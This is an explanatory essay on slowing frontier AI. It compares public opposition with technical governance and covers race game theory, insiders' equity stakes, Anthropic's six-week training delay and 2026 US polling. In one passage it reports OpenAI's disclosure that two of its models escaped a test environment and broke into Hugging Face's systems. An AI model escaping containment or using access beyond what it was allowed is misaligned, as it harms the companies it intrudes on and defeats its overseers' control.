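# Slowing advanced AI: public opposition or technical governance?

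## What are the two routes to slowing AI?

Proposals to slow artificial intelligence (AI) aim to reduce the pace at which companies build more capable systems. Nearly all of them concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which come from a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) lists the dangers that usually motivate these proposals: loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Amodei runs Anthropic, so at least one industry leader shares these worries with the industry's critics.

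People who want to slow advanced AI disagree about how to do it. Some favor the public route, which relies on public opinion, protest, elections, local refusals and pressure on lawmakers. Others expect commercial and national incentives to defeat these efforts, and favor technical governance, which is technical work that lets outsiders measure, monitor, verify or limit AI development.

### Slowdown, pause, stop and regulation

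A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier development, however small. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted the time to work on security and the model's behavior, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI CEO Sam Altman expects AI progress to remain rapid under a slowdown, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

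A pause is a temporary halt to some or all frontier development. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked all AI labs to go at least six months without training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

A stop has no end date and lasts until developers meet some agreed condition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a stop called a "Halt", in which the whole world would stop developing and deploying frontier systems until researchers had good grounds to think they could resume without catastrophe, possibly decades later. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports that some lawmakers want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything.

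Regulation means binding rules on how companies build, test or sell AI, and it does not necessarily slow development. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with US export controls. The suspension kept finished models from customers, which is different from delaying new ones. A moratorium is a legal ban for a set period, for example on building data centers.

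People who otherwise sound alike disagree about whether to slow AI or pause it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for a slowdown and calls a pause or a stop "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a hard push for an international deal.

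### What there is to slow

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text and other data, compare the model's output with what it should have been, and repeatedly adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The first and longest stage is pretraining. Post-training then turns the result into a usable assistant or agent. Developers don't write the model's abilities by hand, which is one reason they can fail to foresee them. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

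Both take compute, the computing work that developers count in operations (FLOP). Compute comes from specialized chips, which companies house by the thousand in data centers that need land, power and cooling. Both routes to slowing AI therefore focus on these chips and data centers. Public opposition can lead a town to refuse a data center's building permit, while technical governance can use inspectors to count the chips inside.

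Compute is also a crude way to decide which models a limit should cover. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) calls the total computation in a training run a good proxy for the model's power and suggests pausing runs above some threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that states prohibit training above a compute threshold, restrict research that would let developers get around it, and verify one another's compliance. Inference on existing models would continue, because the plan assumes that today's models are not catastrophically dangerous.

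That premise holds only until someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. After that, a limit on training comes too late, and governments would have to monitor what people run, down to small clusters of chips. *The Closing Window* says containment at that stage may be too difficult, and would be far costlier than never training such a model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict inference and post-training, because which of them still helps depends on the state of the technology.

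### Who acts, on whom, and through what

In the public route, voters, residents, workers and campaigners put pressure mostly on officials, and sometimes directly on companies, by withholding votes, permits, purchases, labor or approval. This pressure can spread without a central plan. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, expected broad condemnation of AI progress to "trickle into myriad decisions: job choices, lab policies, national laws". Similar local rules could then appear in many places without a treaty, much as social norms do.

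Technical governance starts with engineers, auditors and government specialists. It is eventually aimed at the companies and states that develop AI, but its immediate users are whoever oversees them. Reuel and Bucknall (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define it as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI by finding where intervention is needed, judging whether a proposed measure would work, and designing mechanisms for enforcement, incentives or compliance. In practice, that means measuring what models can do, auditing developers, tracking chips, and limiting who may train or run certain models.

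In one example of measurement, from the autumn of 2026, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reports. The finding didn't slow anyone down, but it gave people outside the company a number to use in their arguments. Measuring tools only provide this kind of evidence until someone with authority sets a limit.

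Alignment research is separate from technical governance, though many of the same people do both. Alignment research changes a model so that it behaves as its developers intend, while technical governance changes what outsiders can know and enforce. A test for deception might serve either purpose, since a developer can use it to help fix the model and a regulator can use it to delay a release.

The two routes also overlap. The 2023 letter was a public appeal, but its demands included auditing, certification and the tracking of large pools of compute. One of the most prominent calls for technical governance in 2026 was a petition signed by insiders (people who build, direct or fund frontier AI).

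### Will and ability

A slowdown needs both the will to impose a limit and the ability to enforce it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls the second an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let humanity halt AI development on demand. One can want that machinery without wanting to use it yet. *The Closing Window* likewise aims to ensure that major governments could still restrain further frontier development if they came to judge it unacceptably risky.

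*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that the architecture for a global pause "is within reach" and that the world now needs the collective will to build it. The insiders who signed the July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* say instead, in a line Nolan quotes, that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the 2025 paper offers a design that nobody has put in place, and it assumes that technical safeguards can mature in time.

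The will to limit AI and the ability to enforce a limit also strengthen each other. A government is more likely to agree to a limit if it can check compliance cheaply and without exposing trade secrets, and a government that already wants a limit will pay to develop ways to check it. It would therefore be hard to tell how much each contributed to any eventual slowdown.

Those who call technical governance more tractable mean that it yields more expected delay, or more reduction in risk, for the same effort. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a campaign has a 1% chance of winning a two-year pause, which gives an expected delay of about a week. Suppose also that a monitoring tool takes the same effort and raises the chance that a one-year agreement will hold by two percentage points. That is also about a week, but only if there is an agreement. If the chance of an agreement is 10%,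 the tool's expected delay drops to about 18 hours. The comparison depends on probabilities that nobody has measured, including the chance of a political agreement, which the tool itself may or may not increase.

Delay can also fail to reduce risk, because its benefit depends on how people use the extra time. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause proposal on these grounds. He argued that the models of that year were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

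### How the question arose

For years, people who feared that AI might end in human extinction worked mainly on making it safe and gave little thought to slowing it down. In December 2022, Grace asked why. Grace counted three things as slowing: reducing the overall pace, moving effort from dangerous projects to safer ones, and halting a category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety. Grace then went through the reasons she had heard for dismissing the idea: slowing would hand the lead to less careful countries or companies, worldwide coordination was hopeless, campaigning would alienate AI researchers whose goodwill mattered, and ordinary people would never follow the argument. Grace objected most strongly to uneven standards, since the same people who thought a treaty absurdly ambitious were setting out to design a safe superintelligence.

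Grace answered the argument that we have to race with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten from the other. Each does better by building, regardless of what the other does, as in an arms race. This changes if there is also an even chance that building, by one player or both, destroys ten units for each. Building alone then loses one unit on average, while nobody loses anything if both hold back. If the other player builds, joining in loses six and holding back loses ten, so the best move is to copy the other player. If destruction is very likely, neither should build, and if it is very unlikely, both should. Grace admitted that the numbers were made up, but the game shows that "we have to race" depends on an estimate of the danger, which people who say it often leave out.

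The pause letter followed three months later. It called for a "public and verifiable" pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. The letter had 27,565 signatures by May 5, 2023, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no such pause took place. The Future of Life Institute conceded that the governance work on its list would take longer than six months, but hoped the proposal would "help channel the political will" for it.

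By December 2026 much of the industry's leadership was asking for some form of slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how company co-founders and chief scientists took up a cause that once belonged to skeptics, academics and local opponents of data centers. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Its 1,324 signers (Simon Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In September six companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and board oversight but leaves the industry to police itself (Zachary Basu, *Trump's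 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). That same day President Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next training run from November to January, and outlined a law that would bind its competitors too.

### The case against slowing at all

Many people think slowing AI is a mistake, most directly because it would mean forgoing benefits. Amodei, who favors a slowdown, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, each year of delay would lead to more deaths. Caution has been deadly before. Grace mentions that US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace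 cites this to show that societies do restrain valuable technologies, but an opponent of slowing AI could cite it too.

Others doubt the risk. When Grace wrote, about half of the machine-learning researchers surveyed put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at no more than 5 to 10 percent. Amodei grants that the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, though he fears that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of AI agents could do catastrophic harm. ABC News reports that some technology leaders bristle at the suggestion that their companies cannot ensure safety on their own.

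Others argue that moving quickly, or giving people wide access to AI, is safer. Safety research may be most productive on systems close to the dangerous kind, and advanced AI might help against other catastrophes. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports two arguments for access. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argues that open models, which anyone can download and run, give defenders against cyberattacks more tools. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that widely available AI helps prevent a few companies and governments from controlling the future. This worry about control applies directly to technical governance, because a rule about who may train a model leaves that power with those who have permission.

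These objections apply more strongly to some proposals than to others. Forgone benefits grow with the length of the delay, so they are a much stronger argument against a stop than against a six-week delay. A year's delay is worthwhile if the risk it removes, multiplied by what is at stake, exceeds a year of benefits. Someone who expects wonderful things from AI can accept that trade, as Amodei does. Doubt about the risk is an objection to delays of any length. If the danger is negligible, even a short delay achieves nothing, and better tools for imposing one would at best waste money. But the easiest such doubt to hold in 2023 was that models were too weak to do harm by themselves, which the break-in at Hugging Face has since disproved.

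## Are AI developers more bound by incentives than the public?

One argument for the public route is that insiders profit from continuing to develop AI, while most other people have no comparable stake in the race. Any company that stops alone loses money and influence to rivals that don't, so the public is freer than insiders to refuse. Because companies need permits, customers, workers and friendly laws, public refusal can hold them back even when they want to continue.

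The argument applies even to insiders who are neither greedy nor reckless, such as a chief executive who is deeply worried about the danger. There is good evidence that insiders are under strong pressure to continue, and fair evidence that most people are under less. The argument is weakest in assuming that people who are free to refuse will do so, because those with little to gain from a race may also do little to stop it.

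### Why a company might race against its own wishes

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. The payoffs below are invented. Higher is better, and the first number in each cell is A's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. If B pauses, A gets 3 points by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 point by pausing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 points each, although both would get 3 if they both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to pause doesn't help, since each company does best by breaking the promise.

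Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

Suppose the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, perhaps because a company that pulls ahead of a paused rival now risks a disaster or a boycott. If B pauses, A now does better by pausing too (3 against 2.5). If B races, A still does better by racing (2 against 1). Mutual pausing is now stable, but so is mutual racing, because in both cases neither company gains by being the only one to switch.

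The outcome then depends on what each company expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 1 + 2*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2 + 0.5*p*, so A should pause only if *p* is above two-thirds. In the original game, no amount of trust would have been enough. Tools that let companies check on each other would matter much more in the second game, since they could raise *p* above that threshold.

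Grace argues that AI may be the second kind of game, because whoever wins a race to build something lethal dies along with everyone else. The payoffs in her game described earlier imply that mutual restraint is stable only if the chance of disaster is above 45 percent, though she doesn't calculate this threshold. A developer who put the risk at 20 percent would still race.

However, that threshold depends on how bad the disaster is. If it costs each player 100 units instead of Grace's 10, restraint becomes stable once the probability of disaster passes about 8 percent. Two executives who agree on that probability can therefore have different incentives if one counts only the company's losses and the other counts everyone's. But neither should hold back if they expect the other to build, unless disaster is at least 90 percent likely. In Grace's game, one builder is as dangerous as two, so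 holding back alone forfeits the prize without making anyone safer.

Grace also tried a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one case, unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half the value of your safety work carries over to the rival's system. You still do best in this case by putting everything into safety, because bringing the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than an even chance of winning. Grace concedes that her models "probably aren't very good", and a rival might use far less than half of your safety work. Even so, a rival's decision to race is not enough to show that you should race too.

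### What insiders stand to lose

Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, 2026 showed how much money its employees have at stake. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the company sold shares at $83 each. Its roughly 5,300 employees held about 1.8 billion stock options at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other shares or share awards. At the sale price, those holdings were worth nearly $250 billion. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts the average employee's stake at more than $40 million. If a slowdown cut the share price by 10 percent, that employee would lose about $4 million on paper.

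The average holding is a poor guide to individual stakes, since at least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more. The seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, so their private interest is smaller than their holdings suggest. But someone who plans to give away billions still has a reason to want a high share price.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, thinks AI companies' financial incentives disqualify them from setting the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Anthropic was preparing its share sale and boasting of a $30 trillion market when its chief executive called for a slowdown. He writes that these incentives are disqualifying even if the concern is genuine.

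The payoffs in the table suggest a less cynical explanation for the same behavior. Both companies prefer mutual pausing to mutual racing, so an executive can sincerely ask for a law that binds everyone while refusing to stop alone. The leading company has an extra reason to ask, since a rule that slows everybody may preserve its lead. OpenAI went a little further than asking. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that it put off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Investors and staff had to wait for their money, although they may still get it.

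Insiders' beliefs also motivate them to continue. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people who lead AI companies tend to already believe in the upside and expect enormous personal rewards from continuing. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a conviction that if a technology can be invented, someone eventually will invent it. A person who believes that would see only disadvantages in stopping, even if their shares were worthless.

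Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some reportedly want to stop training new ones, and some fear that executives will choose profits over safety. If staff believe this and the companies keep training, that is what the incentive argument predicts. But the sources are anonymous, there is no count of how many employees hold these views, and people who talk to reporters about safety are probably more worried than their colleagues.

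The companies answered that they do hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down "even when it costs us". But a company can withhold a model without slowing much. Mills reports that one idea under discussion is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell products that rely on them. That could protect the public from some kinds of misuse while leaving the companies with revenue and an incentive to build the next model.

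Individuals can leave more easily than companies can. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", according to *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

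Coxon's resignation shows that the money doesn't bind everyone. It also shows the limits of one insider's refusal, since he could withhold only his own labor and Anthropic could carry on without it. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, presumably long enough for their stock to vest. If so, equity may affect when people leave, and therefore how long they help build something they fear.

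Insiders may also face few social consequences for their work, and public disapproval is a weak deterrent if they don't live among the people who disapprove. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) quotes Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who told an interviewer that AI will leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," he said, but the prospect didn't trouble him: "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." Teslo allows that this could be indifference or just the result of working among a small group of like-minded people. This is one interview, and Lin was unusually candid.

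Grace warns against assuming that any economic force is overwhelming. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. That large rewards can go unclaimed for years is evidence against the claim that AI is inevitable. It is less relevant to whether AI developers are more bound by incentives than the public, because investors have already noticed AI and paid the people building it enormous sums.

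### Does Anthropic's delay count against the argument?

Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run looks like a counterexample, because it didn't depend on rivals doing the same. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if needed. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic gave up a sizable part of any lead it had.

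That disproves the claim that insiders can never slow down alone, but it doesn't show how much they can slow down. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project modeled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one stage of training but didn't stop its research.

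Another commitment from the same essay could achieve more. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to help improve its successors. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These estimates are medians from one group's model and are very uncertain. Anthropic has so far adopted the waiting period only as an experiment.

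One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a batch of models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Outsiders would need to see the company's training plans to settle this. The independent evaluators that Anthropic has begun to embed among its staff might be able to see them.

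A third commenter thought the delay was real, and described why a frightened company might still refuse to stop. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the company builds it first, and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Stopping would then seem more dangerous than continuing, even though the company sees a one in five chance of its own project going badly. It stays in the race because it has a low opinion of its competitors, and would stay even if it didn't care about money. But every company can reason this way about itself, and they can't all be the most careful.

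Amodei would say that this leaves out incentives that favor caution. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to look responsible. He says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting mechanism but thinks Anthropic only sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing. He adds that Anthropic also induces others to race toward superintelligence by racing to stay in front.

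In practice, then, a company seems able to slow down alone only to roughly the point where it would lose its competitive position. This claim is weaker than the original but still a problem for anyone who relies on voluntary restraint. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. The clearest evidence against the incentive argument would be a leading company that stayed paused while a rival overtook it, and Anthropic's delay was not such a case.

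### The public has stakes too

The public also has a stake in AI. *The Closing Window* warns that as AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, people will notice the immediate losses from restraint more, even if the risks of continuing are larger. They may come to rely on AI for dangerous work, medical research or companionship, and oppose limits on it. Barnett considers this dependence difficult to reverse, but thinks the companies' political influence could be reversed. If he is right, the public is freer to refuse advanced AI now than it will be later, so public opposition also has limited time to work.

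Companies can also try to change the public's preferences. Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint and possibly to use their AI systems for propaganda. He cites one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics.

Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending will reach as much as 2.5 percent of US economic output in 2027, and argues that any decision that hurts AI companies commercially would probably affect the whole economy. AI stocks fell in the week that several chief executives called for a slowdown. Anyone whose pension is invested in the stock market has some financial interest in those prices.

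But a saver with a small stake in AI companies has much less reason to fight a slowdown than the average Anthropic employee. If AI shares fell by 30 percent, a saver with $100,000 for retirement, a tenth of it in AI companies, would lose $3,000, or 3 percent of the total. The same fall would cost the average Anthropic employee more than $12 million. However, 100 million such savers would together lose $300 billion, several times the loss to Anthropic's staff. A politician deciding whether to support a slowdown may give more weight to that combined loss than to each saver's $3,000.

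Defenders of the public route reply that most people's incentives favor caution, even if they have some ties to AI, because they seem likely to lose more from speed than they gain. Most people can expect the bulk of the profits to go to someone else. They worry about their jobs, and they face the same chance of catastrophe as an insider but don't have the $40 million. Teslo cites a poll to argue that most Americans reject even the futures that the labs describe as success, which would mean the public has even less to gain from speed.

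Someone who depends on a chatbot at work loses little if companies take longer to build its successor. Partly for this reason, *The Closing Window* recommends that any limit on training let people keep using existing models, which would reduce political opposition. A slowdown that took those models away would meet much more resistance. So the claim that the public is less bound by incentives than insiders holds up reasonably well, at least for now and for limits on new models.

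### Why people who could refuse often don't

The harder objection comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who asked in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups so often fail to act on interests that all their members share. He answered that members enjoy the benefit whether or not they helped to win it, so each does better by leaving the work to others.

Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people, or $100 billion in total. A volunteer gives up $100 worth of time and raises the chance of success by one in ten million. That effort is worth $10,000 on average to the group, a hundred times the value of the volunteer's time, but only a hundredth of a cent to the volunteer. If everyone were purely self-interested, nobody would volunteer.

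This is the same game as the two-company one, but with millions of players. It helps explain why industries with a few large members are often better organized than the people they affect. A company that expects to lose billions from a law will pay for its own lobbyists, even if its competitors benefit without paying.

On Olson's assumptions, his argument holds even when the danger is extinction, because one person makes so little difference. If the value of a slowdown rises from $1,000 to $1 million per person, the volunteer's expected gain is still only ten cents. Evidence that most people's incentives favor caution therefore shows what they would choose if the decision were theirs, but not that they will give up an evening to campaign for it.

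Olson's theory also implies that the frontier companies should find it easier than the public to arrange a slowdown, since there are only a handful of them. Their leaders did agree, at least in words, within days in September 2026. But competing companies can't simply agree to hold back together. Amodei notes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, so they would still depend on politics.

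Several replies to Olson are better than pointing to the size of the danger. Some ways of refusing take almost no extra effort. People who are voting anyway can vote for a candidate who wants AI slowed, and would save no time by leaving that to others. Residents beside a proposed data center, or workers whose employer plans to replace them, form small groups whose members each have a lot to lose. Olson himself stressed that organizations can attract members with benefits that only members receive, as unions do. People also sometimes protest because they are angry or think it is right, and a theory of material self-interest explains those motives poorly.

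The public may not have to overpower the AI industry, because many politicians would already rather not gamble with human survival. They are reluctant to say so without knowing that voters will back them, and public concern shows them that they can safely act. This is more plausible than a mass movement that forces AI companies to stop, though it depends on officials already being afraid and on voters caring enough about AI to reward them for acting.

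Whether a refusal then binds insiders depends on whom it penalizes. If any company that races loses 1.5 from its payoff in the original table, whatever its rival does, racing alone yields 2.5, less than the 3 each company gets when both pause. If both race, each gets 0.5, less than the 1 from being the only one to pause. Pausing is therefore better in both cases, and neither company has to trust the other. With these payoffs, any penalty above 1 is enough.

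If customers boycott only one company, or its most worried researchers resign, that company may slow down while its competitors keep racing. This kind of pressure also works best on the company most sensitive to it, which may be the most cautious one. National laws can impose the same penalty for racing on every company they cover, but a Chinese developer outside their reach could keep racing without penalty.

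## How many people want AI slowed, and how strongly?

About two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, but few treat it as a leading issue when they vote. Pollsters distinguish a person's attitude toward an issue from its salience, which is how much the issue affects how that person votes or acts. Slowing AI through public opposition requires both a widely shared attitude and high salience, because politicians can safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues.

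### Slower, paused or stopped?

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly. The pace was about right for 27 percent, according to the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Among Democrats, 76 percent said AI was developing too quickly, as did 54 percent of Republicans.

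That question doesn't measure how much slower people want AI to go. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, adults chose among four options for what US companies should do. Forty-seven percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", so 77 percent wanted at least a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

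Politico surveyed more than 2,000 adults in September, and 48 percent agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify pausing development, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58 percent agreed, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters. About two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, so some people who saw that danger did not agree that a pause was justified.

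In November, Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures AI companies hope for. Teslo reports that 58 percent would push a button to stop AI from advancing, nearly twice the share who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll. The wording is a likelier explanation for the gap than a hardening of opinion in the weeks between the polls. Pushing a button is easy and instant, and the question leaves little room for the middle answer that Quinnipiac's respondents preferred. Only 45 percent in the Blue Rose survey wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. At least 13 percent of respondents would push the button without ruling out superintelligence, perhaps because they want it later or under other conditions.

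The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence in late September, defining it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Opposing a product is easier than supporting a law against it, so these results are weaker evidence of support for a ban than they appear.

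Safety rules are more popular than any of these. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Both goals are easy to agree with, and the many respondents who already wanted AI slowed had little reason to be put off by the phrase about slowing down.

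### Costs, China and Trump

Poll answers can change a lot when the question names a cost. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent would support a new data center in their area and 28 percent would oppose it. Support fell to 23 percent if the data center added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50.

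Those are downsides of building AI, but slowing it has downsides too, such as later medical treatments or a fall in the value of people's savings. The questions above about pace and pauses didn't mention these. If a cost of $5 a month can reduce support for a data center by 14 points, a majority for slowing AI could also shrink once people hear what they would give up.

The drawback of slowing AI that politicians mention most is losing ground to China. Slightly under half of AP-NORC's respondents rated competing with China as highly important for US policy on AI, compared with 8 in 10 for human control. But they rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. Pollsters could test this better by asking half the sample whether the US should slow AI, and the other half whether it should do so even if Chinese companies didn't. The added condition would probably change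 Republicans' answers more than Democrats', because Republicans are more likely to rate competition with China as highly important.

Support for a pause also depends on the alternatives a poll offers. A CNBC poll asked whether companies should keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, or pause. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55 percent chose continued development and 27 percent chose a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). In Politico's survey, a much larger share of Trump voters, 44 percent, backed a pause. MAGA supporters are a narrower and more loyal group than Trump voters, but the prospect of regulation without a pause may also have led some people to choose continued development.

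*What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that views of data centers swung in another Politico poll when the question tied the projects to Trump.

### What the exit poll can show

After the November 3, 2026 midterm elections, NBC News reported that 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice of candidate for Congress. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, breaks this down into 23 percent who said crucial and 33 percent who said major. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes data centers as practically a non-issue a year earlier.

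But voters could call any number of issues crucial or major. Ninety percent said this of government corruption, 89 percent of the cost of living, 74 percent of the war in Iran and 73 percent of immigration enforcement. The question also combined AI with data centers, so the results don't separate voters who feared human extinction from those who feared higher electricity bills.

The question also can't show that the issue changed anyone's vote. A lifelong Democrat can sincerely call data centers crucial and still vote as she always has. In a CBS News exit poll, 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

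Few people choose AI when they have to pick one issue. In an NBC News poll in October, only 3 percent named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. The polling firm TrueDot asked 1,952 registered voters for the most important issue in their vote, and 3 percent again chose data centers, which ranked 14th out of 15. OpenAI paid for TrueDot's survey and would presumably welcome a low number, but NBC's matching figure makes the result more believable.

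TrueDot also ran an experiment that helps explain the gap. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent said "a lot" or "some". People readily say an issue had some influence on them when the question assumes that it did. NBC's question was closer to the first version, so its 56 percent probably overstates how many votes the issue influenced.

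Reason counters that 3 percent is a lot for an issue that nobody would have put first in 2024. It adds that anger about data centers adds to a wider anger about prices, which voters do put first. A small group can also decide a close race. If one candidate leads by 51 to 49, the winner changes if slightly more than 1 percent of voters switch sides. But the people who care most about an issue may not switch, because they often support the party that already agrees with them.

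A small but growing share of Americans consider AI a political priority. When the polling group Navigator Research asked Americans to name priorities for the president and Congress, 16 percent included AI in September 2026, up from 7 percent the previous December. Sixty percent included the cost of living (Boudreau 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*).

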